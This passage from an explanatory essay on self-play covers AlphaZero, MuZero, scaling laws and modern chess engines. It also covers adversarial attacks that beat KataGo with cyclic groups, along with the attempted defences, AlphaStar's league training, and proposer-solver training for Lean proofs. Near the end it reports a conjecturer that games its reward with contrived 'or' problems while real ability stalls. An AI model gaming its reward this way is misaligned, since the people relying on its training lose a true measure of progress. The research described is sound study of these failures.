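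The margin over Stockfish was also smaller than the ratio of wins to losses suggests. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored about 57.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 52 Elo points. The gap over Elmo was more than 400, but draws are so frequent between strong chess engines that they compress the Elo scale. In Go, AlphaZero played the AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run, not the 40-day version, which had trained for more than four times as many steps as AlphaZero.

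AlphaZero won these matches while searching far fewer positions than its opponents, about 60,000 a second in chess compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Its network took longer to evaluate each position but directed the search towards promising moves. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's.

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggested why a neural network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with the alpha-beta search that other engines used. Suppose four positions are all worth 0, and the network scores them at +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores, which gives the correct value of 0. Alpha-beta is a minimax search, so when it chooses for the player to move, it takes the highest score, +0.3, and passes the largest overestimate up the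 tree. The argument is sound but incomplete. Stockfish's developers later got excellent results from a neural network with alpha-beta search.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The preprint reported a shorter match, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, and other critics argued that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. The 2018 paper answered most of their objections with new matches:

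| Objection | Match in the preprint | Matches in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish could not spend extra time on critical moves | One minute for every move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish had too little memory for positions it had already searched | 1 GB for 64 threads | 32 GB for 44 threads |
| The version of Stockfish was out of date | Stockfish 8, from 2016 | Stockfish 8, then the development version of 13 January 2018 |
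| Stockfish had no opening book (a store of prepared opening moves) | No book | A further match against a version with a strong book |

AlphaZero won all of these matches by a large margin, as well as one that started from the openings used in the 2016 championship. The hardware still differed, since Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and AlphaZero on 44 cores plus four TPUs. Silver and colleagues replied that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, and that Stockfish could not use TPUs. Any way of equating the two kinds of chip would be disputed. The match in which AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's time is probably the best evidence that the extra hardware did not decide the result.

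AlphaZero was therefore stronger than the Stockfish of early 2018, but its lead may not have lasted long. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers released version 11, which they rated 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. It still used a hand-written evaluation function. The 150-point figure comes from games played under different conditions, so it can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's 52-point margin. Nobody outside DeepMind could arrange a rematch, because the company never released AlphaZero.

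### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out which position follows from each move. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned to do without them in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes three functions that MuZero learns together:

1. A representation function turns the current position and its recent history into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
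2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

The search moves from one hidden state to the next without constructing the boards. To train the functions, the program takes a position from a past game and applies the dynamics function to the next five moves of that game. It then adjusts all three functions so that the predictions at each step better match the search's visit shares and the game's result. A hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

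MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model still worked well in Go when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

MuZero worked without the rules only in its look-ahead, although the paper describes it as learning without any knowledge of them. An ordinary program still ran each game, supplying the legal moves in the current position, carrying out the chosen move and reporting the result at the end. Deeper in the look-ahead, MuZero's search could include illegal moves or continue past checkmate. It soon stopped predicting illegal moves, since they never occurred in its training games.

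MuZero shows that a self-play program doesn't need to be given the rules in advance if it can learn their consequences from play. The rules of all three games were still fixed, and a verifier decided every result, so MuZero is consistent with the claim that self-play needs fixed rules and outcomes that are easy to check.

### How strength grows with computing power

Few researchers could afford 5,000 TPUs, but AlphaZero's algorithm also works on a small scale. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained a version to play Hex perfectly on a 9 by 9 board in just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. Training the study's roughly 200 networks took around 500 hours on such cards. Larger open projects include KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, whose training games come from volunteers' computers.

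Jones found that every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the program played perfectly. Doubling the computation adds about 150 points, enough to win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. The result is similar in a simple lottery where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many units as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones thought the similarity might be a coincidence.

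The computation needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board's side grew by one, so a 9 by 9 board needed about 7⁶, or 118,000, times as much as a 3 by 3 board. Jones could predict the results for larger boards from those for smaller ones. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players place marbles and rotate quarters of the board. They measured a player's strength as γ = 10^(r/400), where r is its Elo rating, so a player with twice the γ of its opponent has an expected score of two thirds. For Connect Four they found:

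- γ ∝ N^0.88, where N is the number of weights in the network and training continues for as long as it helps
- γ ∝ C^0.55, where C is the computation used in training and the network is the best size for that amount

Setting the two expressions equal gives N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. A researcher with ten times as much computation should use a network about four times as large. The exponents for Pentago were almost identical. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such formulas let researchers choose a network's size before they start training.

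An exponent of 0.55 means ten times the computation adds about 220 Elo points, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not account for the difference, though they suggested the choice of game or network might explain it. They also found that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the optimal size given by their formula. DeepMind might have gained from larger ones, but the formula comes from small games and a simpler type of network, so applying it to DeepMind's systems is a large extrapolation.

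Within a single run, each network in Jones's study improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Further improvement took a larger network as well as more games, and each additional 500 points required ten times as much computation. With these increases, the program kept improving until it reached perfect play.

### The strongest chess engines today

Leela Chess Zero is AlphaZero's closest descendant among today's leading engines. It started with convolutional networks and later switched to transformers, the type of network used in large language models. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), one of these transformers was 270 Elo points stronger without search than the project's best convolutional network, despite being smaller.

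*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later network, with 191 million weights, for the chess engine Leela. The network processes the 64 squares separately and learns how much each should affect the others in a given position, so it can connect opposite corners of the board when a bishop is on the diagonal between them. The full engine played more than 100 Elo points stronger with it than with a convolutional network of similar size. Leela gained this strength by using a design made specifically for chess, whereas AlphaZero had used one design for three games.

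The network learned entirely from self-play games, but it did not play them itself. Producing games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, according to Monroe and colleagues, so they trained the network on a fixed set of games from an April 2024 Leela run, all played after the run had levelled off. In early tests, it made almost no difference whether convolutional networks or transformers had played the games, which suggests that the quality of play matters more than the type of network that produced it.

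In August 2020, Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search but added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") to evaluate positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. This makes the network fast enough for an engine that can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the figures for Stockfish 18.

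Much of the training data for Stockfish's network comes from Leela. The developers trained Stockfish 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. They removed the hand-written evaluation function in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. They trained Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all evaluated by a Leela network.

The combination has been hard to beat. Leela beat Stockfish 106–94 in the 200-game final of a championship that began in March 2020, according to Chess.com's *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. Since then, Stockfish has won every TCEC season. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports its twelfth title in a row, a 59–41 win over Reckless, a newer engine, in the season that ended in April 2026. Leela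 was runner-up in the previous six seasons, and its transformers have beaten Stockfish in shorter TCEC events.

Stockfish's evaluation function therefore comes largely from self-play, though indirectly, because Stockfish learned from Leela's scores and Leela learned from its own games. People write the changes to Stockfish's search. The project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, mostly by playing the changed version against the current one. This resembles the self-play loop, with people in place of the learning procedure.

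## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses to a simple strategy

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It trains the same way as AlphaZero, but with many additions. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu explained that DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero simple, which left many easy improvements for others to make. For example, each layer of AlphaZero's network passed information only between nearby points, so information about a fight in one corner took many layers to reach the opposite corner. Wu designed KataGo's network to combine information from the whole board in a single layer.

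These changes greatly reduced the computation needed for training. After the equivalent of 513 days on one graphics processor, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. By 2022 KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 such days. Those figures come from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though human beginners can beat that program.

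### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. They trained their program, the adversary, in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played every game against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The researchers also changed the search. In self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search used KataGo's network for KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and it played by the normal rules of Go.

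A network with random weights would lose every game to the full KataGo. The adversary therefore started against an early version from KataGo's training history and moved on to later ones as it won more often. After that, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit is roughly one simulation of the tree search.)

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while some of the adversary's doomed stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove those stones, but under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo had trained with, they stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

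This could be seen as a scoring technicality, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the corrected program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and this one won by capturing stones.

### The cyclic strategy on the board

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a group of stones that loops round and joins up with itself, then captures the whole loop. This simplified corner of a board shows the last moment of such an attack, with KataGo playing X and the adversary O:

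```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

The point marked with a dot is the only empty one next to the ring of X stones. If O plays there, all 16 stones of the ring come off the board. If X plays there first, X captures the eight stones inside and the ring is safe.

Real loops are larger and less regular, and they take most of a game to build. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the stones KataGo had used to do this. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move until move 189, but it played elsewhere and lost them.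 The researchers thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The top two rows are for KataGo with the restriction on passing. Without that restriction, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The result at ten million visits comes from only fifty games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and a superhuman program should not lose to this opponent at all.

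More search does help KataGo. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move after about 1,600. The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. When KataGo used ten million visits, its last chance to escape came on average about eight moves before the capture, compared with six when it used less search. In five other lost positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. More search helps so little because the network misjudges nearly every position until just before the capture.

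### Why KataGo misjudges a loop

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

Wu's explanation is about how a network might judge whether a group is safe. A group survives if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill. Otherwise its safety depends largely on its liberties, the empty points next to it. A convolutional network can count these by passing partial totals from stone to stone until they reach the ends of the group. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that because a loop has no ends, the totals keep going around it and the network counts the same liberties two or three times.

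Counting eyes twice would do more harm than counting liberties twice, according to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. A group with many liberties can still die, but a group with two or more eyes almost never does. If the network counts a group's only eye again on the second trip round the loop, it will rate a doomed group as completely safe.

A counting method that handled loops would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity. It would barely improve the network's predictions on its training games, because large loops hardly ever occur in self-play. The network has no trouble with the small rings of stones around a single eye, because they occur constantly.

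Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself is responsible. They broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone or swapping two, while keeping every group as safe as before and the best move the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the new position completely differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels of one layer. This rules out explanations unrelated to the shape of the group, though it doesn't prove that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

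### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Ordinary good play is far less effective against KataGo than the simple strategy. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes the terms of a July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started with two stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reported that Shin lost the first game and won the other two. He planned to protect his initial lead.

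The strategy does not work against people. Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. People, who could adapt better, used cyclic attacks to beat both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Timbers and colleagues, working separately, trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

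### Three attempts to fix it

Wu began to correct the flaw in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate went back up to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, together with two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points of the board directly. They then trained a new attacker against each:

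| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used loops. The one that won 56% of its games built a longer and larger loop than the original, and the one that beat the nine-round defender kept a very small group inside its loop. To a person, these are minor variations on one idea and equally easy to defend against.

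The nine-round defender could usually beat every attacker it had faced, but this did not prepare it for new ones. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early stage of the original adversary, and this attacker had never played the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% as much training as the final defender, it beat that defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

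Another attack doesn't need a loop. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

The transformer's defeat suggests that the flaw does not come only from convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play instead. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and style has little incentive to explore, and it may settle into one of the mediocre stable states that Pollack and Blair described in backgammon.

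In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The original adversary beat the ordinary convolutional network in 70.44% of games, but beat a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in only 23.91%. The design of the network therefore seems to matter after all, although Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, the test that earlier defences failed. The convolutional network lost most of its games even though it had never learned from self-play, which suggests that the cause is a shortage of loops in the training data, common to human games and self-play. Every game in the test began with a loop already on the board, so the results don't show how easily the adversary could create one.

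### Where the flaw stands in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because he and others have added many more examples by hand. Training to correct such blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can occur with different numbers of liberties, eye sizes and neighbouring groups, in too many combinations to cover with examples, whereas people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

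KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. There seems to be no published test of the cyclic attack on them. The results so far suggest that they would be harder to attack but not safe.

KataGo had fixed rules and a perfect verifier, so these conditions are not enough for self-play to produce a program without serious weaknesses, even if they are necessary.

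### Equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory offers a standard for a player with no weaknesses. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average against any opponent, provided that the game is fair or the players take turns going first. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. This doesn't win much against a bad player, but nobody can beat it in the long run. The guarantee doesn't extend to games with more than two players or games in which the players gain by cooperating.

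A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent scores against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but the average score of any opponent that beats the strategy gives a minimum. If a win is +1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 points per game. If the players take each colour equally often, the exploitability of KataGo at 4,096 visits was therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

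Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. But real self-play tests a program only against the opponents it produces. KataGo's opponents did not build large loops and attack them, so KataGo never lost that way and its training did not correct the weakness.

### Going round in circles

In non-transitive games, self-play can fail even if it covers every strategy. Here are fifteen versions of a rock-paper-scissors program under two training rules, starting each time with one that always shows rock:

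- Beat the latest version: R P S R P S R P S R P S R P S
- Beat the average of all earlier versions: R P P S S S R R R P P P S S S

In the top line, the fifteenth version is as easy to beat as the first. The bottom line shows fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play* (1951). Each new version chooses the best reply to all the moves earlier versions have played, and here ties go to the move used least. After rock, paper and paper, for example, another paper would win once and draw twice, for a total of +1. Scissors would win twice and lose once, also for +1, and is chosen because it hasn't been used yet.

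After fifteen rounds, a player using fictitious play has chosen rock four times, paper five times and scissors six times. An opponent can gain at most one point in fifteen games, on average, against someone who mixes the moves in those proportions, for instance by always playing rock. If this pattern continued for 150 rounds, the gain would fall to one point in 150 games. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

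However, only the average of the versions improves, and the latest version still plays a single move every time. A program that uses fictitious play therefore has to keep its old versions and pick among them, or train a network to imitate the mixture. It also has to find the best reply at every step. This takes simple arithmetic in rock-paper-scissors, but in Go, Wang and colleagues needed more than 2,000 processor-days to find even a good reply to one fixed opponent.

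### Transitive and cyclic games

Most games combine contests of strength with rock-paper-scissors cycles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) showed how to split any such game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A player's rating is its average result against everyone in the population, itself included. The transitive part of a result is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest.

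Take a population of KataGo, the adversary and a competent amateur, and assume that KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary:

| Player | Against KataGo | Against the adversary | Against the amateur | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 0 | −0.946 | +1 | +0.018 |
| Adversary | +0.946 | 0 | −1 | −0.018 |
| Amateur | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings make KataGo a slight favourite over the adversary, by 0.036 points, but it loses by 0.946. The cyclic part is therefore −0.982, and these three players form an almost perfect game of rock-paper-scissors. In a population of a thousand ordinary Go players and one adversary, KataGo would have a far higher rating than the ordinary players or the adversary, and the cycle would barely affect the ratings. An Elo table can therefore look reliable for years if nobody in the pool plays the strategy whose results contradict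 it.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in many games of skill form the shape of a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play extremely badly, many ways to play at middling strength, and few ways to play almost perfectly. If they are right, self-play might go in circles for a while at middling strength, but it should have less trouble near the top.

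The attack on KataGo fits this picture badly. Cycles in the picture connect players of similar strength, but this one connects a superhuman program to a novice. Wang and colleagues take it as evidence of significant non-transitivity at a high level of skill. KataGo may instead be far from the tip, since a perfect player would beat every opponent that can be beaten. The picture could then be right about perfect players and still be little reason for confidence in the strongest existing programs.

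### AlphaStar's league

One remedy is to train a program against a large population of opponents, including some trained only to find its weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near its own forces. The game's strategies form many cycles. For example, an early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender.

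AlphaStar did not start from random play. Its network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained twelve copies together in what it called a league:

| Type of player | Number | Main opponents | Return to the human-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one for each of the game's races | Current main agents and past players of every type | Never |
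| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents | After beating them in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players of every type | One chance in four each time the league saves a copy |

A main exploiter plays much the same role as the adversary in Go, except that its victim keeps learning. When the exploiter finds a weakness, the league saves a frozen copy of the exploiter, and the main agents have to play that copy from then on. League exploiters look for strategies that would work against the whole population. By the end, the league contained about 900 players.

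Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players, with harder opponents chosen more often. One way to weight opponents is (1 − x)², where x is the agent's chance of winning. An opponent that the agent beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats twice in ten gets 0.64, so the second is chosen 64 times as often. The remaining 15% of games were against exploiters and old main agents that the agent could no longer beat, so that it would not forget how to deal with them.

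In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared a league of main agents alone with one that included both types of exploiter. Adding the exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they more often lost the ability to beat their earlier versions.

The final AlphaStar reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The twelve learners each used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs for 44 days, nearly 17,000 chip-days in total.

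These results show that a league can produce a very strong player in a game full of cycles, but they are weaker evidence that league training removes exploitable flaws. AlphaStar played its rated games anonymously, so its opponents could not study it for weaknesses. KataGo also had a superb record in public play for three years before anyone trained a program specifically to beat it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest population training as a possible remedy in Go, but they did not test it. The main obstacle may be the computation needed to find enough different attacks. In their nine rounds of attack and defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

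## Proofs and programs: systems that set their own problems

In self-play, a game program's opponent supplies problems that get harder as both sides improve. Mathematics and programming have no such opponent. A program can practise on a fixed list of problems, but it soon stops learning from those it always solves and learns nothing from those it never solves.

Newer systems therefore divide self-play between two roles. A proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. (Papers on theorem proving often call them the conjecturer and the prover.) Both are usually language models, and often copies of the same one. A round goes as follows:

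1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver attempts each problem several times.
3. A verifier checks every attempt.
4. A learning procedure makes the solver's successful attempts more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of problem that earned a high reward.

The game between proposer and solver is not zero-sum, because a proposer that scored a point whenever the solver failed would soon write only impossible problems. The proposer's reward has to depend on how much the solver can learn from a problem. That is hard to measure, so most systems estimate it from how often the solver succeeds.

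### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

The solver typically makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the scores are the same and the solver learns nothing from the problem. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the solver's chance of success and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 92% when p is 0.01.

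A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, with no reward if none did:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

On average, the reward favours fairly hard problems that the solver still has a reasonable chance of solving. The table gives the highest reward for exactly one success in eight attempts, but a proposer can't guarantee that result. If the solver has a 1% chance on each attempt, all eight usually fail and the proposer gets nothing. When the chance of success on each attempt is p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. This is only 0.07 when p is 0.01, reaches its maximum of 0.65 when p is about 0.26, and falls to 0.1 when p is 0.9. Some systems instead use 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest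 when the solver succeeds half the time.

### Lean, a verifier for mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that checks the proofs. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second proves this by citing a theorem from Lean's library. If it cited the corresponding theorem about multiplication, Lean would reject the proof.

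Longer proofs consist of many steps, called tactics. Each tactic settles the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Proving a theorem is then much like a one-player game in which the position is the list of remaining goals and the moves are tactics. A finished proof either passes or fails. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that Lean also provides information along the way, such as which goals remain and why a tactic failed.

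Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not whether the statement means what its writer intended or is worth proving. Both limits matter when a program writes the statements.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps and, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), has a value network like AlphaZero's. Whenever it finds a proof that Lean accepts, it trains the language model on that proof, which helps it with harder problems later.

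AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a faulty translation could still be useful if it produced a false statement the system could disprove.

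If a problem is still too hard after this training, AlphaProof trains further, specifically for that problem. It generates many variants and practises on them and the original until it finds a full proof. It did this during its test on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

People translated the six contest problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the threshold for a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it has limitations on other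 kinds of difficult problems. AI systems have since performed well above this level.

AlphaProof is only partly a self-play system. In its main training, it learned from its own proofs of problems that originally came from people, which is closer to the expert iteration that Anthony and colleagues used for Hex. In the later stage, it practises on problems it generated itself, which is self-play in the wider sense. Even then, the proposer does not improve, because a fixed Gemini model writes the problem variants, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues point out in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026).

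### A third role, to judge the problems

Bailey and colleagues studied what happens in a long run when the proposer learns too. They took 5,000 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that earlier researchers had translated into Lean automatically. They removed those that a language model judged impossible because of translation errors. The goal was to solve as many of the remaining 3,323 as possible.

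Their system starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean. Copies of it fill three roles: solver, conjecturer and guide. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem it has never solved, the conjecturer writes a related but simpler one, which the solver also attempts. The guide gives each new problem a score g between 0 and 1, based on how closely it relates to the unsolved problem and how cleanly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is:

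R = (1 − s) × g

The first factor is set to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. If the solver proves a problem in two of eight attempts, the problem receives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 when the guide scores it at 0.8, but only 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 when the guide scores it at 0.1.

After 200 rounds, the system had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model does with four attempts at each. This does not show that the small model is a better prover in general, because it had made 6.3 million proof attempts, many of them on these problems, and its total includes every problem it solved at least once.

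A more useful comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the same small model practised only on the original problems. Self-play solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that this method never solved, although it also ran for about twice as long. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimated that self-play would level off at about 67% of the problems, which is 7% higher than ordinary training.

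Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to write contrived problems. More than 80% of them eventually had conclusions containing "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. "A or B or C" is true if any of its parts is true. Adding parts probably made a problem harder to work through without making it impossible, which a reward of 1 − s favours.

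This is an example of collapse, in which a system keeps earning reward while its real ability stalls or falls. Lean checked the proofs correctly throughout, and the solver had more solvable practice problems than before, but they were less useful for solving the original ones. The estimated ceiling was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points, and this one is 1.6, so the guide's benefit is probably real but modest.

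Other changes did more harm. When the conjecturer had neither the unsolved problems nor a guide, training on its problems worked no better than ordinary training. Keeping the conjecturer fixed, as in AlphaProof, helped somewhat, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer wrote. With a different learning rule, the solver began to give nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem. Its solve rate on each problem moved towards 0 or 1, so the conjecturer received almost no reward and stopped learning.

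The guide scores problems by judgment rather than verification, so its scores can be wrong. The researchers wrote its instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. Like Samuel's piece-advantage term, the guide contains human knowledge and stays fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that learns too.

### A theory of growth without a ceiling

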